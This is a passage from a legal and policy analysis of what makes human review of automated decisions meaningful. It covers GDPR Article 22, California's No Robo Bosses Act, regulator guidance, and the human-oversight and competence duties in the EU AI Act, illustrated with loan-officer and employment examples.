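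The minister's power under Article 22D could make the test more predictable, but it could also weaken the test. The minister might, for example, make a regulation that treats a review as meaningful if the overseer has authority and access to the file. Organisations would then know what to provide, but a review would satisfy the law even if the overseer never read the file.

The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. It covers when a decision is "solely" automated and what each safeguard involves, and it will feed into a statutory code of practice. The law firm Wiggin notes that the draft defines "decision" broadly, which makes it harder to argue that a score or a ranking is only preparation for one. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the ICO expected to issue the final version in the summer.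 An article for the legal directory Chambers gives employers a practical rule that covers the intervention but not the person carrying it out. Under this rule, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it.

Practice seems to fall well short of even this. On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on its work with more than 30 employers who used automated tools in recruitment. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, these employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), likewise refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

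In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement in automated decisions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers a wide range of uses, including the profiling of prisoners and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. According to Crick's summary of the committee's reasoning in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the person must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would add that the person needs the permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

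The committee's finding has no legal force, but its standard is more demanding than a test of whether the officer has authority and examines the case. An officer who sees the score first can study every document and still interpret it in light of that score. An organisation could make the officer's view more independent by hiding the score until the officer has recorded a provisional view, and a regulator could check whether it had done so. But a software log will not show whether that view is "objective", which depends partly on the officer.

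### What Californian employers must corroborate

California's No Robo Bosses Act differs in that its rules on human review cover only discipline and dismissal, and attach duties to decisions in which a human took part. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that it would be the first law of its kind in the United States.

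The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars some uses of automated decision systems outright, such as using them to break employment or civil rights laws, infer an employee's protected status, or predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output for such a decision, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The Act does not define "primarily", and employers and the authorities will probably disagree about what it means. The Act has no general exception for contract or consent, although a collective agreement can waive its provisions and some federal aviation and defence work falls outside it.

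To corroborate the output, the overseer must use either the data behind it or other relevant information. The Act's examples of other relevant information are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the overseer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. This gives the overseer more authority than the Working Party's condition does, because the employer cannot lawfully override the overseer's adverse conclusion. The employer can still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

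The word "or" weakens the duty considerably. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing an employee because her scanner recorded too few parcels. An overseer may check the recommendation against the scanner data and find that it matches. If the scanner was faulty, or a supervisor had moved her to other work for two weeks, the recommendation would be wrong but would still match the data. A conscientious overseer would ask the supervisor, but the text does not clearly require it.

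Earlier versions of the bill required a human to conduct an independent investigation. In the March 2026 version, this applied even when an output merely assisted a decision, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. By June, another California Legislature analysis shows, it applied only where the employer relied primarily on the output. The final text dropped the requirement and allowed the overseer to use the system's own data. Checking whether the output follows from that data can reveal calculation errors, but an independent investigation could also have found errors in the data.

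The legislature narrowed the bill in other ways too. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it removed the workers' own right to sue, replaced "worker" with "employee", and took "deactivation" out of the main duties. The last two changes make it doubtful whether the Act would help a driver in the position of those who complained about Uber. (The word "deactivation" survives in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently as a leftover.)

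Even so, the Act addresses two problems that Article 22 leaves open. An employer that relied primarily on a system must say so in a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must also state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and whom the employee can contact. Employees can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. California thus provides this information even when a human reviewed the decision, while human involvement may be the reason a person loses it under the GDPR.

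The other problem is proof. Under the California statute, once someone has shown in a legal action that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the duties to corroborate and notify. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar position by weighing Uber's evidence.

The penalty is $500 per violation, which the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can pursue. If each dismissal counts as one violation and a review takes an hour of a manager's time at $60, skipping the review is cheaper whenever the employer expects the authorities to catch fewer than about one case in eight. The courts can also grant injunctions and punitive damages, so the employer's risk may be higher. But the authorities will have to find the cases, and the employees who know about them cannot sue under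 the Act.

The Act does not require the overseer to be trained or to understand the system. But under separate regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which the Act leaves in place, human involvement in a significant decision counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The first condition resembles the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent, although it requires only knowledge of the output. Businesses must comply with the Californian regulations from January 2027.

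### Facts that authorities can prove

It is easiest for an authority to establish that no person took part in a decision. That was enough in the case of Ola's deductions and, subject to the appeal, for the fine on Uber. Where a person did take part, the courts in the two leading rulings relied on indirect evidence. The Court of Justice relied on a finding that poor scores almost always led to refusals, and the Court of Appeal on Uber's failure to show that its employees' work amounted to a real review.

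Both courts based their decisions on actual influence, the condition that records show least directly. They assessed it by looking at outcomes across many cases and expecting the company to produce the evidence. Neither court calculated how long human review took, although time is the condition that outsiders can calculate most easily. The power to change the decision did not settle either case. Nobody needed to prove that the employees in Kraków lacked the authority to leave an account open, and the lender in the SCHUFA case was free to ignore the score.

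No authority in these decisions found that an employee had examined a case fully but lacked the knowledge to judge it, or had judged it out of prejudice. Courts and regulators applied Article 22 without assessing any overseer's ability or motives, which gives some support to the narrow account.

These cases offer limited reassurance because they ended before the reviewer's ability could become an issue. If no one reviewed the decision, or the company cannot prove that anyone did, it makes no difference how able the reviewer would have been. People are also most likely to complain under Article 22 when they suspect that a machine decided about them. Someone turned down by a prejudiced loan officer who had read the whole file would more naturally bring a discrimination claim, and the judgment would contain little about human intervention. The cases therefore show that the narrow test can catch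 absent and nominal overseers, but none shows whether it is enough for other overseers.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment decisions for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in parallel. Recruiters usually exercise judgement, but often only over the candidates the software has put in front of them. If 500 people apply for a post and a recruiter carefully interviews the ten with the highest scores, the recruiter has made a real decision about those ten. The authorities will have to determine whether there was also a human decision about the other 490.

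## The view that the organisation must show the intervention works

Uber lost in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal because it could not show that its employees had carried out a real review. Lazcoz and de Hert think every controller should hold such evidence before anyone sues. They argue that human intervention "will not work without human governance", so the organisation has to design the review, measure what it achieves and change it if it achieves too little. Their account is still narrow, but it requires more of controllers than the Working Party's conditions do.

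### From the applicant's right to the bank's duty

Lazcoz and de Hert begin by pointing out that an individual right to a human reviewer does not guarantee the applicant a good review and leaves most files unexamined. They cite Reuben Binns, who notes that review on request favours people with the resources to mount a challenge and reveals only wrong refusals, since someone wrongly granted a loan has no reason to complain. Suppose a bank's software makes 50 mistakes in a month, 30 of them wrong refusals and 20 wrong approvals. If one in ten of the people wrongly refused asks for a review, the bank's staff will look at three of the 50 mistakes.

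Intervention on request helps people contest decisions, but Lazcoz and de Hert put more weight on keeping controllers accountable, a purpose they think legal writers usually forget. Human involvement is meant to keep a bank, for example, in control of the decisions for which it is legally responsible. A bank that accepts whatever its software produces has lost that control, even if no customer ever objects.

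This makes intervention part of accountability, the principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR. A controller is responsible for complying with the regulation's other principles, including lawfulness, fairness and accuracy, and must "be able to demonstrate" that it complies. Article 24 requires it to take technical and organisational measures for this purpose. Lazcoz and de Hert regard the overseer as one of the organisational measures. They conclude that intervention is meaningful when the controller can demonstrate that its overseers "contribute to lawful, fair and accurate data processing".

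That conclusion goes further than the text. Article 5(2) obliges the bank to show that it processes data fairly, but does not expressly require each safeguard to make a measurable contribution. One could also object that the accuracy principle concerns data, not decisions, since a bank can make a bad decision from a correct payment history. Lazcoz and de Hert rely here on the Working Party, which told controllers to consider accuracy at every stage of profiling, including when they apply a profile to a decision about someone. Their reading is reasonable, but a controller could contest it.

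A conscientious officer who is wrong more often than the software satisfies the Working Party but fails Lazcoz and de Hert's test.

### What the bank would have to write down

They propose using the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a documented analysis of risks and safeguards that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing begins. Its main advantage is its broader scope, because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Article 35 omits that word. If the bank turns its automatic refusals into recommendations for a loan officer, it may escape Article 22 and the applicant may lose the safeguards that article provides, but the bank must still assess the system.

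Every DPIA must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the controller should also record how far humans are involved and at what stage. Lazcoz and de Hert say the bank should also identify the paragraph of Article 22 under which it operates and explain how much discretion its officers have, how they interact with the software, and how that interaction changes the overall pattern of decisions.

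The bank can settle some of this once, for instance by writing an officer's authority into the job description. But it has to keep checking whether officers consider the relevant data, because someone who is careful at first may later approve everything. Article 35 calls for a review at least when the risk changes, and Lazcoz and de Hert want the assessment to continue for as long as the system runs. In an opinion, the Dutch data protection authority likewise holds that a DPIA must fully cover compliance with Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

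### Two overseers with the same override rate

How often overseers depart from the software can be a very misleading measure, although it is the most obvious one. Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, and the bank knows that 50 of them are wrong. Each overseer overrides 40 of the 1,000.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 5 |
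| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 80 |

Both have an override rate of 4 per cent, but A detects 80 per cent of the errors and B detects 10 per cent. B also creates 35 new errors. The software alone would have made 50 wrong decisions, so A's review reduces the number by 40 and B's increases it by 30. With yes-or-no outputs, a review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. (If wrongly refusing a loan does more harm than wrongly granting one, the bank should weight the errors before it compares the totals.)

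The bank also has to check the outputs that an overseer confirms, not just the overrides, even though nothing seems to have happened in the confirmed cases. A third overseer might correctly override five wrong outputs and confirm the other 995, of which 45 are also wrong. Checking only the overrides would miss those 45 errors.

### One decision or a thousand

Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that an organisation can hardly show that intervention is meaningful by asking whether an overseer changed a particular decision. They argue that nobody can tell from a single decision whether automation bias affected the person who made it. The example of overseers A and B supports this argument, because both might override the same wrong refusal and their records of it would be identical.

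Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to a Dutch consultation, mentions "selective automation bias", in which an overseer follows the algorithm for one group of people but relies on personal judgement for another. Each decision may look defensible on its own, so the bank would notice the bias only by comparing how often the overseer departs from the score for applicants from each group.

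Lazcoz and de Hert present their view as the opposite of the legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega's. In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, Noto La Diega (2018) pointed out that the Working Party's examples do not cover cases where an algorithm decides and a human then reviews the decision. Noto La Diega wrote that such a review could arguably count as meaningful, but that this would need assessment "on a case-by-case basis".

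The two sides may be closer than Lazcoz and de Hert suggest. A "case" in that sentence could mean a bank's whole lending process rather than a single loan. A court could then examine that process by looking at 1,000 of the bank's files, which would satisfy both sides.

The individual decision also matters because the right in Article 22 belongs to the applicant, and a good average does not prove that anybody reviewed her file. Overseer A may have confirmed her refusal in three seconds. If the log records this, she has strong evidence that she did not get a review, however well A performs over the year. A single record can rarely prove that a review was good, however. Lazcoz and de Hert are right about how to detect automation bias, but a process that usually works can still fail an individual applicant.

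Noto La Diega would protect the person affected more simply, by applying the right whenever no human being is "clearly taking the final decision". One reason is that she often cannot tell whether the human was a passive operator. Under this approach, she would not need statistical evidence. It would also bring more decisions under the prohibition, including some in which a careful reviewer had improved the result.

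### Designing a review that can work

The Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025 turns much of this thinking into practical questions about intervention that takes a decision outside Article 22(1). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guidance as help for organisations. The March consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains how a review can fail under each of its four headings.

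The questions about people concern what a human might notice that the software would miss. In the draft's examples, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary payment look like fraud, an address field is empty because the person lives at a protected address, and a warehouse system flags an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. Overseers can correct such mistakes only if they can obtain the missing facts and have permission to use them. The organisation can test whether they exercise their own judgement by having them decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with it.

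Technology and design affect overseers before they begin to deliberate. A red risk score can suggest that someone has committed fraud. If overseers work through a list sorted alphabetically by town, someone in Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone in Zoetermeer. The authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that overseers cannot assume there is something wrong with everyone on the list.

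Process covers timing, workload, authority and support. Authority can be missing in practice even where it exists on paper. In one example, a manager sees at once that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. An organisation that checked only the manager's job description would miss this problem.

The part on governance is closest to the view of Lazcoz and de Hert, whom the draft cites several times. The authority recommends testing the algorithm together with its overseers before deployment. The test should show how long a review takes, what knowledge the overseers lack and which variables they think the algorithm has left out. The organisation can record the results in its DPIA, and should then monitor the process and change it where necessary. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guidance includes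 override rates among the metrics for this monitoring.

The authority warns against tunnel vision, since an organisation could spend years improving the review of a decision that is unethical in itself. A good detection rate shows that overseers apply the bank's criteria correctly, but those criteria might be wrong.

### Finding errors that nobody reported

To calculate a detection rate, an organisation must know which outputs were wrong, and it rarely learns this in the course of ordinary work. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for the EU institutions, includes several ways to find out.

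One way to test whether human intervention works is to regularly feed anomalies into the system and measure how accurately and quickly overseers respond. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls a similar exercise mystery shopping. A bank might mix 50 fictitious applications with wrong scores into an officer's normal work. If the officer rejects 40 of these scores, the bank can estimate a detection rate of 80 per cent without waiting to see which borrowers default. The EDPS says such tests must not affect individuals or impair the overseers' performance.

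Another method is to re-examine a sample of past decisions; the EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example. The sample should include different kinds of outcome, such as approvals and refusals. Unlike planted errors, the errors in this sample are ones the software actually made, but there may be very few. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 files from 1,000 will contain about five errors. An overseer who normally detects 80 per cent of errors would catch three or fewer of those five roughly a quarter of the time, and could look mediocre through bad luck. The bank would need to combine many samples before judging any overseer.

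For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, the EDPS also wants more than one person to review the output independently. Suppose two overseers each miss 20 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of errors, or two out of 50, will get past both. If both are misled by the same score, they may miss the same ten, and the second review will catch nothing the first missed. The organisation should therefore keep the first overseer's conclusion from the second, and probably withhold the score from both at first. The EDPS also wants the organisation to document how often overseers disagree and to set a procedure for resolving disputes.

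The results are supposed to reach people who can act on them, so under the checklist managers receive regular reports on measures such as the error detection rate and override frequency. Top management gets training in oversight too. When something goes wrong, the organisation looks for the underlying cause rather than someone to blame. It also reconsiders the review whenever the system changes, because an update can make the overseers' earlier training obsolete.

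Wagner thought that operators with real agency would change decisions regularly, but the EDPS gives a reason to be wary of frequent overrides: a system that needs constant human correction is poorly designed, and the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. An accurate system with alert overseers would have few overrides and a high detection rate. A system with so few errors that its overseers had hardly anything to detect would have the same results, so planted errors are useful even when the software performs well.

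### How the figures can go wrong

Overseers may behave differently when they know that someone is counting their interventions. When Poland's public employment services introduced a profiling algorithm, staff received a handbook stating that the system recorded every change, such as a correction to the data. They rarely overrode the algorithm, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes to fear of punishment for errors. One employee recalled a trainer's warning not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". An analyst who saw only the low override rate might have concluded that the algorithm was nearly always right.

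Managers can distort the override rate in the other direction by setting a target. Suppose the bank expects 40 overrides in every 1,000 outputs, and an officer meets the target by choosing files at random. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the officer will fix two of them on average and overturn 38 correct ones. The bank will then have about 86 wrong decisions, and its override rate will match that of Overseer A.

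Defenders of the organisational account can accept all this, because the Dutch authority treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation. It also acknowledges that monitoring can discourage overseers from questioning an algorithm, and thinks careful communication can help prevent this. The EDPS adds a formal power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. An employer could also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest override that turns out to be wrong, though staff may not believe it until they have seen a few such overrides go unpunished.

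Planted errors are harder for an overseer to game, as long as they look like ordinary cases. But the organisation chooses which errors to plant. If the bank plants only misplaced commas, its officers will score very well, but it won't learn whether they notice a model that penalises people for where they live. It could test them better by drawing on errors that past complaints revealed, or by letting an outside auditor choose the errors. The EDPS's checklist includes independent audits that cover the overseers' role.

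### Who checks the assessment

Most of this evidence comes from the organisation being assessed. Lazcoz and de Hert concede that DPIAs are "mainly self-assessment", and the EDPS says its own checklist is also for self-assessment and is not a formal test of compliance. The GDPR does not require a controller to publish its DPIA, so the applicant may never learn that the bank measured its officers' performance or see the results.

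The person affected also has little influence on the assessment. The controller must seek the views of those affected only "where appropriate", and Levitina notes that it may decide not to for commercial or security reasons. Even when consultation happens, it can become a formality. Levitina also warns of "compliance washing", in which an organisation puts compliance with the rules ahead of protecting people. Even a 60-page DPIA with a good chapter on human intervention could be used in this way.

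Lazcoz and de Hert reply that supervisory authorities can control these assessments. Levitina adds that an organisation's data protection officer, who independently monitors its compliance, can advise on the DPIA and check that the organisation carries it out. How well this works depends on the officer's understanding of the technology. Both safeguards work better if the organisation keeps the underlying records and not just its conclusions. Respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted controllers to document their processes so that an outside supervisor could trace how a decision was made. One suggestion was to give overseers a way to register disagreement with the algorithm.

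Self-assessment is therefore a serious weakness for applicants but a smaller one for regulators. If a bank claims a detection rate of 80 per cent, an authority can ask for the planted cases and the logs and repeat the calculation. It can check much less if the bank states only that "trained staff review all applications". How well this protects people depends on how often authorities ask for the evidence.

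### When the review turns out to be useless

If the bank does everything properly and finds that all its officers perform like Overseer B, Lazcoz and de Hert would have it try dividing the work differently before giving up. They refer to a model from Binns in which algorithms find patterns across many cases while humans attend to individual circumstances. The officers might stop second-guessing the score and concentrate on what it leaves out, such as why the applicant missed instalments. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation would involve the human earlier, so that the algorithm never presents a finished decision.

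If no arrangement works, Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that the bank is taking decisions based solely on automated processing. It must then rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) or stop. If the software is a high-risk system under the AI Act, they suggest that the bank also share its findings with the provider, who is responsible for designing a system that people can oversee.

This conclusion is convincing for officers who approve every score, but much less convincing for Overseer B, who changed 35 correct outputs. A human made those 35 decisions against the software's advice, so it is hard to call them "solely" automated. It seems more natural to say that the bank has breached its duties of fairness and accuracy, or has failed to take adequate measures under Article 24. The exceptions in Article 22 would not excuse that. If the bank obtained explicit consent and removed B from the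 process, its wrong decisions would fall from 80 to 50, which suggests that measuring the effect of human review can sometimes strengthen the case for automation.

Lazcoz and de Hert recommend trial and error, and accept that meaningful and accountable intervention may prove impossible, in which case the regulatory system should provide better remedies.

A controller also has a reason not to test whether intervention works, because a regulator or claimant could use a recorded detection rate of 10 per cent against it. The accountability principle is meant to remove this advantage, since a controller that cannot demonstrate compliance is in breach even if it has no record of poor results. But an organisation that does not expect anyone to ask for evidence will still be better off not testing.

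### An intervention without an intervenor

Levitina builds on Lazcoz and de Hert but thinks their account is incomplete. She argues that the GDPR makes the controller accountable for arranging meaningful intervention but sets no quality requirements for the human part of the decision. A DPIA can describe when the loan officer sees a file and how many outputs the officer overrides without covering whether the officer is qualified or impartial. Levitina would therefore have the DPIA assess the overseers themselves.

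One answer is that a measured result already reflects the overseer's qualities. If Overseer B is untrained, tired or prejudiced, the problem will show up in a detection rate of 10 per cent, and nobody has to judge B personally. Focusing on the organisation may also be fairer to its staff. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned against shifting responsibility to individual overseers when errors often result from wider choices. They feared that an overseer's presence could legitimise a system while making it less accountable.

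But the bank cannot tell from the detection rate what to do about B. Training would help an officer who does not understand the score, but not one who has only two minutes for each file. The figure also comes late. By the time the bank has compared 1,000 outputs with the right answers, 80 people may have received wrong decisions, some of which a check on the officer's knowledge could have prevented. The EDPS seems to recognise this, because its checklist includes defining the competencies sought for each role in critical systems and periodically testing how overseers decide without the software's help.

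Test results are least informative where there is no agreement on what counts as an error. A bank can plant a wrong income figure and count who notices, but it is harder to test whether overseers correctly decide if an applicant's illness justifies an exception, because experienced officers could disagree about the answer. The bank would have to assess the overseer's reasons, which would take someone who knew enough about lending and the software to tell a good reason from a bad one.

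## The view that overseers must be competent

Tests can show that a bank's officers review loans badly, but not whom the bank should have appointed. A broader account therefore sets requirements for the overseers, starting with their knowledge and skills. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, and Levitina argues that the law should also make organisations check that their overseers are competent.

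### One decision with two parts

A loan applicant receives one decision, even if software calculated a score and an officer then read the file. Levitina calls this combination human-automated decision-making and thinks organisations should govern it as a whole. But the officer may know too little about lending, trust the software too much or too little, or bring prejudice into a decision that was sound until then. Levitina therefore wants organisations to hold overseers to "the same rigorous standards" as the systems they oversee.

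The comparison has limits. A bank can run its software on 10,000 old applications in an afternoon, while an officer would need months to read them. An officer also has rights as an employee. But Levitina is right that a bank is inconsistent if it validates its software and then lets an untested person reverse the results, because part of its decision process remains unchecked.

She adds that the bank needs good overseers whether they act before the decision or as a remedy after it, although the GDPR sets no qualifications for either role.

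### Levitina's instruments

Levitina would mostly build these standards into documents that organisations already keep. Internal policies would state what qualifications overseers need and how they should monitor the system, intervene and report problems. A detailed job description would apply these requirements to a particular post. For a loan officer, it might require two years in lending and the ability to explain the main inputs to the score. The bank would reassess its officers periodically and keep training them.

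Overseers should also be able to explain why they overrode an output and what they expected to happen as a result, so that an auditor can trace the human part of the decision. But Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone if they think they could not justify changing it. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes the same imbalance. If disagreeing with the system takes more justification than agreeing, a support tool can become the decision-maker without anyone noticing. A bank could reduce the imbalance by also requiring reasons for some randomly chosen confirmations. If overseers overrode the system in 40 of 1,000 files, explaining 40 confirmations as well would mean writing 80 short notes in total.

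Levitina would use impact assessments to examine the overseers as well as the software. The AI Act requires some deployers, including banks that score individuals' creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe the arrangements for human oversight, but Levitina finds that the Act concentrates on the system's risks and neglects the quality of the human contribution. She would add job descriptions, periodic assessments of overseers and provision for second opinions, for example from the data protection officer. Amendments adopted in 2026 let deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment in the FRIA, so one examination of the overseers could serve both. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template, and many deployers will probably assess only what it covers.

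Finally, organisations would tell people whenever software contributed to a decision, and would explain how far a human took part and how the two interacted. The loan applicant might learn that an officer read her file after seeing the score. That would help her decide what to complain about, but it would not show her whether the bank treated similar applicants the same way. Levitina acknowledges this limit and suggests that organisations representing many people could do more with such information, although their resources are small.

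### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

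- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

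Article 14 concerns the oversight that the provider makes possible, but staff at the bank may not read even an excellent manual. Article 26(2), as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. "Competence" here must mean ability, because the article lists authority separately, so the Act avoids the ambiguity in the Working Party's guidelines.

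Article 4 covers staff more generally and applies to all AI systems. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and too burdensome, especially for smaller ones.

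The same regulation left Articles 14 and 26(2) unchanged but postponed them from 2 August 2026.

| Provision | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, design for oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
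| Article 26(2), competent overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

In December 2026, the Act does not yet oblige any bank to appoint a competent overseer. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A recital extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model, so a bank could apparently install an unchanged 2026 scoring system in 2029 without having to comply with Article 26(2). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

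Article 26 will also help with a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, where an applicant may lose her right to information because a human took part in the decision. Under the AI Act, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. Levitina feared that organisations would avoid this duty by claiming that their system had no "material" influence on the decision and so was not high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines even if a person takes part in the decision, which makes one version of that claim harder to defend. For credit scoring the claim would fail anyway, because the exemption for systems without material influence does not cover those that profile individuals.

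### Competence on paper

Levitina thinks the Act's requirements for overseers "risk existing only on paper". The Act requires deployers to appoint competent people, but does not expressly require deployers to check that these people are competent or to include them in the organisation's accountability framework. A bank could, for example, send its officers on a half-day course and never check what they learned.

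A defender of the Act can point out that Article 26(2) requires overseers to actually have the necessary competence, so a bank whose officers lack it is in breach even if they all hold certificates. The weaker wording of Article 4 should not change this, because Article 26(2) imposes a separate and more specific duty. Sterz and colleagues also expect the Act's substantial fines to encourage compliance.

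That answers the claim that the Act requires only paperwork, but a regulator would still have to discover the breach. The deployer has little reason to help, since it keeps its "freedom to organise its own resources" and can choose how to assess its staff. Even before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* stated that Article 4 did not require measuring employees' knowledge. Levitina's periodic assessments would give the regulator evidence of what staff know.

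### What a loan officer needs to know

The AI Act does not break competence down, but a loan officer needs at least four kinds of knowledge to review a score properly.

Knowledge of lending lets the officer interpret the facts in a file. A self-employed plumber who received almost nothing in January may have been paid in February for all of January's work. An experienced officer will look at the whole year, while a newcomer may conclude that the applicant can't afford the loan. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about doctors, who are better able to recognise a system's wrong diagnosis if they have substantial experience of the disease.

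The officer must also know the system's limits. If the bank's model was trained mainly on people with long credit histories in the country, its score for someone who arrived last year may be little better than a guess. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. An officer who doesn't know whether "income" means last month's pay or a yearly average cannot tell that the plumber's score is based only on January. Expertise in the field does not make up for not knowing the system. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots knew how to fly but were inadequately trained on a system that automatically adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser. They struggled to override it in emergencies, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

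Overseers need some statistics to interpret a warning. Suppose 500 of 10,000 loan applicants would default, and the software flags 80 per cent of them along with 10 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 400 people who would default and 950 who would repay, so only about 30 per cent of the flagged applicants would default. The bank may still be right to refuse many of them, since 30 per cent is six times the rate among all applicants. But an officer who assumes that a flagged applicant will probably default is wrong about seven in ten of them, and may not read a letter that explains an applicant's missed instalments.

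Officers also need to know their own biases. Article 14 names only automation bias, which Sterz and colleagues find odd because many other biases affect oversight. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An officer who approved a loan last month to a baker who then defaulted may see every baker as risky. Another is anchoring, where a score the officer sees first pulls their judgment toward it. Knowing about a bias does not remove it, so in practice this part of competence consists largely of habits, such as forming a view before looking at the score.

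Few people will be equally good at all this. Article 26 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so a bank could have a lending specialist and a statistician work together. Each would need to know enough to recognise when to ask the other.

### Power, knowledge and self-control

Sterz and colleagues do not include competence in their definition of effective oversight. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of an overseer who can do that. They arrive at four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, the last of which concerns the overseer's motives.

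Overseers have causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much they need depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone using a tool that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the recommendation and report the fault to the provider. Pseudo-options do not count, so a loan officer has no causal power if the "approve" button works but an overnight update restores the refusal. But an unattractive option is still real, so on this definition an officer who fears awkward questions has the power to override and chooses not to use it. The EDPS instead treats such fear as a lack of agency. Its view is more useful for a bank, because it prompts the bank to examine what happens to officers who override.

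Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The knowledge doesn't have to be complete, but it is useless without the power to act on it. In 2020, for example, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades. According to the EDPS, the algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how it was applied.

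Overseers have self-control if they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove self-control, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts. Sterz and colleagues prefer a reading on which someone who hits a stop button by reflex still has it. Employers can influence self-control by designing the work well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research about work design, also connects epistemic access with mastery of the job. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

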